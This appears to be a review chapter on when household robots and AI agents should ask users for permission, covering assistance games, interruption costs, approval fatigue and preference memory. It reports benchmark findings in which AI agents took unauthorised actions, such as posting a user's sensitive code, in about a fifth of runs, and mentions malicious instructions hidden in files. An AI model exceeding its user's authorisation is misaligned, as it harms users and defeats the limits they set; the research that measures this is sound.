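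The strict rule makes most sense for a few kinds of irreversible action, such as discarding, deleting, sending and buying, because the list of features is then short and doing nothing is usually harmless. For example, a user might tell her robot to ask before it throws away anything except food and packaging, but let it wash and tidy without asking.

### Asking only when the plan depends on the answer

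Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a less restrictive approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent share a goal that only the person knows. The agent treats her preferences as an unknown fact about the world. It can ask her a question as one of its actions, and it can switch between learning and working at any time.

An agent that plans well in such a game asks only about preferences that matter for its current task, and tries to keep its options open until it knows more. In the kitchen, it could wash the white mugs first and wait to ask about the chipped one until the rubbish is about to go out. If the user makes herself tea in the chipped mug before then, the robot has learned something about her preference without asking. A robot following the 2018 method would have asked its one question before doing anything.

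Both approaches avoid questions whose answers can't affect the plan. They differ when the answer could affect the plan but probably won't. The strict robot needs permission to bin a mug from the matched set, while the assistance agent can bin it without asking if the risk is small enough. The assistance agent can therefore finish more of the work, but it can also throw away a mug whose importance it has never considered.

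An assistance agent has no fixed rule to use if its model of the user is wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that the usual form of assistance requires a model of the person's reward function, and that even slight errors in this model can be catastrophic. Early demonstrations of assistance took place in very simple simulated worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and propose a method that scales to more complex settings. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since developed the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, where the assistant sees only what the person does.

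Designers could combine the two approaches. A robot could use probabilities to decide how to tidy and when to ask, but still need explicit permission before it destroys anything.

### Whose permission counts

So far, the person giving the instruction has also owned everything in the kitchen. If a guest tells the robot to clear up, her permission to throw away the mug shouldn't count, because the mug isn't hers. Zhang, Durfee and Singh leave the case of robots that answer to several people for future work.

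A robot in a shared home has to distinguish between the person who gave the instruction, the owner of the object and anyone else the decision affects. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) concentrates on the last group. Its benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 computer-generated household scenes in which a robot has to choose between reasonable actions that favour different values. The scene-generation instructions count people as affected if the robot's choice directly touches their body, possessions, schedule, routine, access to information or well-being. In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal. It arrives with an empty bin when the owner has stopped to look through a box of personal mementos.

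This definition helps a robot work out whom to consider, but it doesn't specify who can give permission. One reasonable rule is that anybody in the household can ask the robot to move or wash things, but only the owner can let it discard them. If an object has several owners, such as a mug that two sisters inherited, the robot would need permission from both. If each sister has a 60% chance of agreeing and their answers are independent, the chance that both agree is 36%, so the robot will discard fewer things.

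The owner's permission may still not be enough. If a man owns a vase that his daughter loves, a considerate helper would at least mention her before throwing it away. The robot could consult people like the daughter without giving them a veto, but that is for the household to decide, and its members may disagree.

Even if a household agrees on a rule, a robot may not follow it. Han and colleagues tested ten small vision-language models that robotics researchers use. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's behaviour over privacy. When the researchers told a model which value to put first, and this conflicted with its usual choice, it picked a correct action in only 13.4% to 24.6% of cases. Choosing at random would have been right about 20% of the time. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, its accuracy stayed below 30%.

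Larger models would probably do better. Training on RobotValues also helped, raising the accuracy of one of the smallest models in these conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. But a household couldn't rely on an untrained model of this kind to follow an instruction such as "my daughter's privacy comes first".

### Agents that exceed their authority

Software agents usually receive their permissions in ordinary sentences, and they often exceed them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement of this so far. It borrows from the law of agency, in which one person (the principal) authorises another to act for her within certain limits. The paper counts exceeding those limits as a failure even if it does no damage. For example, an agent asked only to suggest which emails to delete has overstepped if it deletes some, even if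 they were all advertisements.

The team collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a description of success and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right solution, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The software didn't block the unauthorised actions, and the agent could always finish the task without them. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who answered its messages and refused any unauthorised action it proposed.

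Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and its settings. It was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task.

| Comparison | Unauthorised action | Unauthorised action |
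|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | low: 19.3% | high: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the unauthorised action | yes: 17.9% | no: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure to overstep | malicious text: 17.6% | ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | yes: 14.0% | no: 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, but the last two differences are statistically significant. The ordinary circumstances included vague instructions and tempting items next to the ones the task involved. A robot told to "clear the kitchen" faces both when it finds a chipped mug near six dirty white ones.

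The researchers built the tasks from known failures, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. It could also be too low even for the test, because they counted only actions they had listed in advance.

Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped less often in those runs, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, because agents that ask may be more careful in general, and some tasks may invite questions but give the agent little reason to overstep. Agents that asked still overstepped in one run out of seven, so asking about one action evidently doesn't prevent an agent from taking another without permission.

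Teaching an agent which actions to avoid may not teach it to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways of training agents on examples of mistakes. None of the trained agents learned to ask on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. The results fit earlier evidence that models need examples of good clarifying questions.

Designers can also enforce permissions outside the model. The surrounding software can withhold the tool for deleting files, or require the user to confirm each deletion, whatever the model has inferred about her wishes. This is harder with a robot that handles crockery, because it uses the same grasp to put a mug in the cupboard as to drop it in the bin. The software would have to recognise the mug and check where the robot is about to release it.

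## What questions cost the person who answers them

Making a household robot ask before every irreversible action protects the people who live there, but it also interrupts them. In the decision rule for the mug, the burden of a question was c = 0.2, a fifth of the benefit of a clear windowsill, but nobody had measured that figure. Experiments on interruptions show what it must include.

Suppose the user is writing an email in the next room when the robot comes in and asks if it can throw away the brown mug. She answers in one word, but doing so takes five steps, shown here with invented times.

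| Step | What the user does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | breaks off in the middle of a sentence | 4 |
| Understanding | works out which mug the robot means and what it wants to do | 3 |
| Recalling | remembers what the mug is and why it was on the windowsill | 4 |
| Answering | says no | 2 |
| Resuming | finds her place in the email | 2 |

The answer itself takes only 2 of the 15 seconds. The total also leaves out annoyance, which may matter more to the user than the time. A warning might make it easier to stop and resume. Hodgetts and Jones (2003) interrupted people solving a computer puzzle to study whether a short time to prepare helps them resume it. A robot could give the user that time by knocking and waiting until she looks up.

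### Good and bad moments to interrupt

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether people mind an interruption less at some moments than at others. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that a boundary most viewers had marked would be a good moment to interrupt, and the middle of a less clearly defined step a bad one. In a document-editing task, for example, the good moment was just after a correction and the bad one was during it.

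Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. They did each kind of task four times, once without an interruption and once each with an interruption at a good, a bad and a random moment. The interruption filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the students had to choose a title for it before continuing. After each task, they rated the experience on scales from 0 to 5.

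| Rating | Bad moment compared with good | Random moment compared with good |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |
| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |

The students also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment instead of a bad one. All these differences between good and bad moments were statistically significant. Between good and random moments, only the difference in time pressure was. The experiment therefore gives a system more reason to avoid the worst moments than to search for the best one. (The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction, but a rise of 56% in one direction is a fall of 36% in the other.)

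The timing of the interruption had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, but the log recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed small delays. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, measured these delays more finely. Twelve people edited videos, planned routes and revised documents. Occasionally, always between two steps, a window appeared and asked them to make a decision about imaginary shares. The researchers measured the time between closing the window and the first action back in the task, and kept 337 of the 360 measurements.

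Three of the seven features of these gaps between steps best predicted the delay. People resumed sooner when the gap separated major stages of the task, when they had little to keep in mind, and when the next step was easy. Together these features explained 26% of the variation. Iqbal and Bailey also trained a small neural network to classify the delay after each gap as short, medium or long. It was right 53% of the time with 12 new people and two new tasks, compared with 33% for random guessing and 47% for always answering "short". The typical delays were 0.5 seconds after the gaps it classified as short, 1.0 after medium and 1.7 after long.

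These delays are much shorter than the roughly 20 seconds that people spent on each decision about shares. But the researchers had told people to resume as quickly as possible, and stopped timing at the first action. Someone could have clicked on the document without remembering what she had been about to write.

In both experiments, a researcher watched the person's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. The robot in the kitchen can't see the user's email, but it can see her come in to make tea, which is probably a better time to ask about a mug than any it could pick while she is at her desk.

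### Asking about an object while the user handles it

EgoAsk, the system that Hu and colleagues built, is meant to make recalling easier by asking about objects while the user is busy with them. She wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot, and the system chooses its questions as follows:

1. It picks out an object in her view and matches it to its record of that particular object.
2. It looks up household tasks in which the robot might later handle such an object, such as filling a cup with water or putting it away.
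3. For each task, a language model (GPT-5) lists personal facts that could affect what the robot does. For each fact, it makes up two possible answers and explains how each would change the robot's choice of object or action.
4. It drops the facts that the robot already knows and postpones those the user recently declined to discuss.
5. It scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 for its connection to what she is doing now, and from 0 to 2 for its later usefulness. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product. If every product is 0, it doesn't ask.

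The third step is a rough test of the value of information. If the robot will have to bring the user coffee, it should ask who owns the cup, because the answers "this is my cup" and "this is my brother's cup" lead to different choices. It shouldn't ask where she bought the cup, because it would bring the same one whatever she answered.

This test leaves out how likely each answer is and how much harm a mistake would do, which a full calculation would include. It also depends on the list of tasks. If the list included fetching, washing and putting away but not throwing away, nothing the user could say about her grandmother would change what the robot did with the mug, so the system would have no reason to ask. Because the scores are multiplied, a treasured mug that plays no part in what she is doing scores 0, however useful her answer would be.

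Hu and colleagues tested the system with 18 people aged 19 to 33, who tidied everyday objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. Each person did three rounds of five objects. In one round, they decided what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in the third, it asked only after they had finished and moved away from the table. The order varied between people. In both rounds with questions, the robot looked for the same kinds of information and could ask at most three questions per object. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden.

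| Measure | User decides what to teach | Questions during tidying | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still didn't know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 11 | 5 |

Overall workload didn't differ significantly, but some parts of it did. People found it much easier to keep track of what information the robot lacked when it asked questions, whether during or after tidying. Several said that without questions they didn't know what it needed to know. One person would never have thought to explain which drinks went in which cups.

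Answering questions afterwards required significantly more recall than either alternative. One participant went back to the table to look at an object before answering. This result is less certain than the previous one because it comes from a single questionnaire item. The researchers had planned to combine three, but people's answers to them were barely related. The questions came later, all together and away from the objects, so the study can't show which of these differences made recall harder.

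The evidence on interruption is weaker still. Ratings were highest for questions asked during tidying, but the overall difference between the three conditions wasn't significant (p = 0.096). In a direct comparison, the difference between questions asked during and after tidying was just significant (p = 0.046).

Eleven of the 18 people gave their top ranking to questions asked during tidying. Some of them noticed the interruptions but preferred them to having to remember details later or worrying about what they had left out. Others liked to finish tidying first and then answer somewhere comfortable. Delays in the system added to the disruption, and one person had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first one.

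Hu and colleagues didn't measure how accurate or complete the robot's knowledge was at the end, so the study shows which way of teaching people preferred, but not which taught the robot most. The objects also weren't the participants' own, and people may answer more readily about a borrowed cup than about something they inherited.

The running example also differs from this study in who is doing the work. The study's participants were handling the objects they were asked about, but in the example the robot is clearing the kitchen while the user writes an email, so its question is unrelated to what she is doing. The closest equivalent to EgoAsk would be for the robot to leave the mug on the windowsill and ask about it the next time she drinks from it.

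### What the agent loses by waiting

A question that waits for a convenient moment may come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave software agents 84 tasks with missing information and measured how much less the information helped when it came later. They supplied it at a fixed point rather than letting the agents ask. That point ranged from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. They ran four models from late 2025 more than 6,000 times in total.

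The table covers two kinds of missing information. A *goal* is what the user wants to receive, such as a file in a particular format, and an *input* is where the data are. Each number is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
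| Using software tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Using software tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. An agent that has built everything around the wrong file format has to start again. The value of learning an input fell more gradually, and an agent can sometimes find the right data by exploring.

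In the code repairs, even information given 90% of the way through helped, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that information given after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. In the tool tasks, receiving the goal late made almost no difference, and only receiving an input very late seemed to do harm. Each row is based on 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, the agents failed so often that the effect of timing was hardly visible.

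Delay also wasted work. In the company tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from zero when the information arrived 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

In a separate test, three of the models were told that information might be missing and could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value in the tool tasks.

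Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula suits a question about how to arrange the cupboard fairly well, because each mug the robot puts away makes a late answer less useful. It works badly for the chipped mug, because throwing the mug away might be only one action in 200. C would then be 0.5%, and the formula would still give the answer almost all its value even though the mug was gone. The value of an answer about a single irreversible action depends on whether it arrives before that action. The robot loses little by waiting hours to ask about the mug, as long as it doesn't throw the mug away first.

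### When people stop considering the request

So far, this section has assumed that people think about each question. People who receive many similar requests may stop doing so, which makes their answers quicker but worse. After fifty harmless requests, reading the next one carefully will probably waste time, and saying yes lets the work continue. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue* in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, its programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or modified files, and users approved 93% of these requests.

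Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic found stronger evidence in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

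The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the difference may arise because people who approve requests quickly get through more of them in a session.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't make them safe, but notes that the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

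The trial matters for households because a permission is only worth as much as the attention behind it. Take the mug on the windowsill, with its 17% chance of being special. Suppose its owner always agrees to throw away an ordinary mug, and is as inattentive about a special one as the testers were about dangerous commands. She would then wrongly say "bin it" 86.4% of the time, so

P(special | "bin it") = (0.17 × 0.864) / (0.17 × 0.864 + 0.83) ≈ 15%

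Her permission would lower the probability only from 17% to 15%, and the robot would have interrupted her for almost nothing.

The user's real error rate is probably much lower. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and they had to recognise danger in a line of computer code. The user would immediately understand a question about "your brown mug", and she cares about the mug. She would also get far fewer requests than a programmer, unless the robot asked about every object. So the trial shows that people can stop considering requests that are nearly always safe, but not how soon this would happen in a kitchen.

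Anthropic's remedy doesn't apply here either, because an automatic check can recognise a command that would be dangerous for almost anyone, but not a mug that matters to one person. Automation could still remove the questions about white mugs and food scraps, leaving her with fewer requests and more reason to think about each one.

The form of a request may also affect how carefully people consider it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, but the gap is also consistent with people looking harder at one large decision than at many small ones. If they do, a robot could get a more careful answer by showing the user everything it intends to throw away before it empties the kitchen bin.

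### Cheaper ways to ask

If the robot batches its questions, the user stops and resumes only once. With the invented times, five separate questions take 5 × 15 = 75 seconds. Asked together, they take 51 seconds, with 6 for stopping and resuming and 5 × 9 = 45 for the rest. But the study of EgoAsk suggests that recall can be harder afterwards. If recall took 9 seconds per question instead of 4, the batch would take 76 seconds, one more than asking separately. The robot could make recall easier by bringing the objects or showing a photograph of where each one stood.

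Batching also prevents the robot from using one answer to choose the next question. In the earlier example with a door and two rugs, asking one question at a time in the best order took 1.7 questions on average, while a batch would have to include all three. A long batch can bring back approval fatigue, since the user may check only the first two items before approving the whole list.

**Waiting for a pause** should reduce annoyance, and it makes recall easier if the pause comes when the user is near the object. But the robot finishes later and has to keep undecided objects somewhere safe. It also has to detect the pause, which the researchers did themselves in the experiments. The wait needs a deadline, such as the evening before the rubbish collection, when the robot must either interrupt her or keep the mug.

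A question can also become useless before the assistant asks it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking again just before asking, and dropping or postponing the question if the user has moved on.

A question asked before the task starts barely interrupts the user, because when she says "clear the kitchen", she is already talking to the robot and thinking about the kitchen. This is the best time to settle what she wants done, such as whether to include the windowsill, because a late answer could mean redoing the work. However, the robot can't yet ask about things it will find only when it opens the cupboards, and if it asks an open question about the whole kitchen, she can mention only what she remembers.

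A question budget limits how many times a robot can ask for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) gave a simulated robot arm such a budget while it learned to pick up a cube. The arm asked only when its progress stalled or got worse, and had to wait after each request before asking again. It learned to succeed every time with about half as many requests as an arm that always asked, whereas an arm that got no help succeeded 61% of the time. But an arm that asked about as often at random moments also succeeded every time, so the test shows that the robot needed less help than it could get but doesn't show that it chose good moments to ask.

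A household robot with a fixed budget of questions may use them up on trivial matters. If it can ask three and asks about the shelf, the tea towels and the bin bags, it has none left when it finds the mug. Designers could reserve some questions for irreversible actions. They also have to decide what the robot does when it has no questions left. The safe choice is to leave alone any object it is unsure about, but with a strict limit, it will then sometimes leave clutter that it could have cleared after one more question.

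An assistant can let users set how often it asks, since people differ in how much interruption they will accept and the user knows when she is busy. One participant in the EgoAsk study wanted a way to pause the questions, and Horvitz's LookOut let people set their own thresholds for acting and asking. The weakness of this approach is that users feel the annoyance of every question but rarely see the mistakes that questions prevent. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests off.

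When a user turns off permission requests in Claude Code, the agent acts without asking. A household robot could respond differently. If its user tells it to stop asking questions, it could continue with the dishes but leave a chipped mug on the windowsill, without treating her impatience as permission to throw anything away.

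## How far one answer reaches, and how long it lasts

A user will put up with more questions if the robot doesn't repeat them. Suppose she answers the question about the chipped mug with "Don't throw that mug away." The robot can store this, but it also has to decide what her answer covers, because her words fit at least five readings.

| Reading | What the robot does later | How that could go wrong |
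|---|---|---|
| This mug, from now on | keeps this mug and treats everything else as before | it bins her grandmother's sugar bowl |
| All chipped mugs | keeps every chipped mug | the cupboard fills up with broken crockery |
| Everything from her grandmother | protects the sugar bowl too | it can't tell which things those are, and she may not want them all |
| Only this user's mugs | keeps hers but bins her flatmate's | the flatmate treasured one of them |
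| Only today | stops protecting the mug tomorrow | it bins the mug next week |

Applying a refusal too widely usually does less damage than doing the same with a permission. If the robot applies "don't throw that away" too widely, it keeps some rubbish, but if it does so with "yes, bin that one", it may destroy something she loves. It should therefore extend refusals to similar objects more readily than permissions. It still can't extend every refusal, because it would soon be unable to clear anything.

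Under the earlier rule for one mug, permission to bin one mug can cover another only if the other's chance of being special is below 0.2% after the robot hears the answer. The mugs in the white set already meet this condition, but the brown mug on the windowsill has a 17% chance of being special, and permission to bin a white mug hardly changes that.

### What reuse adds to the value of a question

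The value of information calculated earlier was for a single decision, but an answer is worth more if the robot can reuse it. Suppose the user mildly prefers her mugs on one side of the shelf, the robot thinks the two sides are equally likely, and each mug on the wrong side loses 0.1 points. For one mug, the answer is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points, less than the 0.2 points lost by interrupting her, so the robot should guess. But if it puts away six mugs a day for a month, the same answer applies to 180 decisions and is worth 9 points.

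Answers also go out of date. If v is the value of an answer each time the robot uses it, and s is the chance that it still holds on the next occasion, the expected total is

v + vs + vs² + … = v / (1 − s)

With v = 0.05 and s = 0.9, the answer is worth 0.5 points, so the robot should ask. If s is 0.7 instead, the answer is worth only 0.17 points, and the robot should keep guessing. The formula slightly overstates the value of asking, because the robot might learn the same thing by seeing the user move a mug. It also gives an outdated answer a value of zero, although acting on one can do harm.

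This is a reason to ask "Where do you keep your mugs?" instead of "Where does this mug go?" A general question is riskier when the assistant is throwing things away, because a user asked "Can I throw out chipped mugs?" may say yes while thinking only of the white ones.

### Rules from a few examples

A robot can also work out the general rule itself. The best-known early system of this kind comes from Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*. It works as follows:

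1. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet.
2. A language model summarises them as a rule: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet.
3. The software takes the categories from the rule, here "light-coloured clothing" and "dark-coloured clothing".
4. The robot photographs each object on the floor, and an image classifier picks the category that fits best.
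5. The robot puts the object where the rule sends that category.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, in which the system had to place objects that were not among the examples.

| Method | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without the user's examples | 45.6% |
| Copy the most similar example, using a hand-built dictionary of word relations | 67.5% |
| Copy the most similar example, using a text model (RoBERTa) | 77.8% |
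| Language model with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Copy the most similar example, using a model of images and text (CLIP) | 83.7% |
| Language model's summary | 91.2% |
| Summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The language model, a version of GPT-3, is now very old, but the comparison is still informative. Writing down a rule before applying it raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points with the same model and examples.

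In real rooms, the robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The rule chose the right place for every object the robot located. The failures occurred when the cameras missed objects, when images were misclassified, and when the robot dropped items or threw them badly. *RoboTidy* (2025), a later benchmark for tidying, describes TidyBot as having limited robustness across varied environments.

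We can't learn much about exceptions from either figure. With a summary written by a person, the model placed 97.5% of the new objects correctly, so almost everything in the scenarios followed a rule that somebody could state. Some rules had exceptions, such as shirts on the sofa and all other clothes in the closet, and TidyBot handled those well. But each exception covered a whole kind of object, and the examples included objects of that kind.

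The grandmother's mug is a single object, so examples about other mugs would not cover it. The classifier has no way to set it aside, because it must choose one of the two to five categories in the rule. If the user's examples had led to the rule "put damaged crockery in the bin", the robot would have photographed the mug, correctly classified it as damaged crockery and binned it, and better cameras would only make this outcome more likely.

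Wu and colleagues also report the opposite error: the model's summary sometimes just listed the examples, which gave the robot no guidance on new objects. Older models did this more often. One of them placed 84% of the example objects correctly but only 76% of the new ones.

A robot that stores both rules and exceptions could avoid the worst of this if it checks the exceptions first. It could then follow both "bin damaged crockery" and "never bin the brown mug with the chipped rim". To recognise that particular mug, it would need a photograph or some other record of the object, not just the word "mug".

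### Using the right answer at the right moment

Storing an answer doesn't help if the robot fails to use it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, which earlier showed agents falling back on common sense, also measured how much worse they perform when they have to rely on memory. The agents did each task twice, first with full instructions and later with a request such as "my favourite mug" that made sense only with the memory. The researchers made sure the right memory was always among those the model received.

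| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Adding more memories to the prompt made the models perform worse, even though the prompt still included the relevant one. Keeping personal facts in a separate, organised profile made them perform considerably better. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

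Newer models seem good at following a personal rule they are given. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reversed the house rule in 57 cases where a model had followed it. The models followed the reversed rule in 56 of those cases, so they weren't just doing what most households would want.

Getting the right rule into the model's context is harder. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four months of work and private life for four users based on characters from two television comedies. Each user had preferences about how the assistant should behave, including when it should ask for confirmation. The users never stated these preferences as settings, but they reacted when the assistant got them wrong.

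Four recent models chose the right behaviour at least 96% of the time when given the correct preference. Without any memory, they did so 49.6% of the time, only slightly above the 45.2% expected from random choice. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better than no memory. They found earlier tasks on similar subjects, but only 7 of 334 searches returned a preference that applied. A plain text file of notes, which the model read in full every time, raised the score to 59.2%.

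The file also made the assistant apply answers too widely. When a preference differed between work and private life, the assistant got both versions right in 21.8% of cases without memory and only 14.4% with the file. For instance, one user asked in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The notes recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. *OP-Bench* (2026) argues that most tests of memory overlook over-personalisation, so a system can score well and still serve its user badly.

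For the mug, this suggests writing down where an answer came from along with the answer. From "She said to keep the brown mug while we were clearing the kitchen," a later reader, human or machine, has some way to judge how far the answer extends, which they wouldn't have from "Keep mugs."

### When the user changes her mind

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, by Liang, Kruk and colleagues, combines questions before an action with corrections after it. In their example, a robot doesn't know what Kate likes to drink, so it asks, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink. The robot brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by now she prefers coffee. Asking prevented a mistake on the first day. On the second day the robot applied her answer too broadly, and on the third it relied on a preference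 that had changed. Both times it didn't ask because it was confident in what it had stored.

The system stores each preference as a short note. When Kate says something new, the system looks for the most similar note. If the two are similar enough, a language model merges them. Otherwise, the system adds a new note.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users in household tasks and 20 in online shopping. The agents learned each user's preferences, then learned again after the researchers changed those preferences. After each stage, the agents had to rely on memory alone. The table shows the share of tasks they got right using GPT-4o.

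| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed | Shopping, original | Shopping, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory. It stopped asking because it had notes, even though they were out of date. Most of the improvement in these tests came from corrections, and adding questions raised the final scores by only a few points. Questions helped mainly by preventing early mistakes, before the agent had learned anything.

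Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T tasks, a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous, and the agent asks k questions with m possible answers each about every ambiguous task. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

K + γT × m^(−k)

The second term shrinks quickly as the agent asks more questions. If 300 of 1,000 tasks are ambiguous and the agent asks two three-way questions about each, the second term is 300/9, or about 33. The first term doesn't shrink, because the agent discovers each change by making a mistake.

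Making one mistake each time a preference changes is acceptable when the mistake is bringing Kate the wrong drink, but not when it is throwing something away. If the user once told the robot to get rid of a vase but now wants to keep it, the robot should find that out before it acts.

Merging similar notes also risks losing exceptions. "Throw out chipped mugs" and "don't throw out the brown chipped mug" are very similar sentences, so a careless merge could drop the second. Liang and colleagues' tests included no irreversible actions, so they don't show how much this matters.

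### Routines that come back

Some changes are temporary. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes in which a resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that normally stays in the kitchen is usually on the bedside table. The robot has to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody tells it about the illness.

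The researchers compared robots that kept a record of every sighting with robots that kept only written notes, which a language model revised each night. One robot used no language model and looked first in the room where it had last seen the object, then in the room before that. The table shows how often each robot's first choice of room was right, and how far that figure fell on the first day of each illness.

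| What the robot keeps | First room right | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| Rooms in order of last sighting, no language model | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Notes only | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes only, in a "playbook" format | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |

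Robots with the sightings coped about twice as well with the second illness as with the first, while those with only notes hardly improved. When the researchers deleted the sightings from the first illness, the simple robot lost all its improvement. The figures for the two illnesses come from only three simulated homes and one fairly small language model, so the direction of the differences matters more than their exact size.

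The notes failed because they left out the reason. A week after the recovery, the robots had 426 notes between them about objects in the rooms they had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone had been ill. Most gave a time of day or the word "always". In a further test, the researchers told the model that a resident was ill. The model then predicted well where his things would go, but in seven of eight runs it later dropped the illness from its notes.

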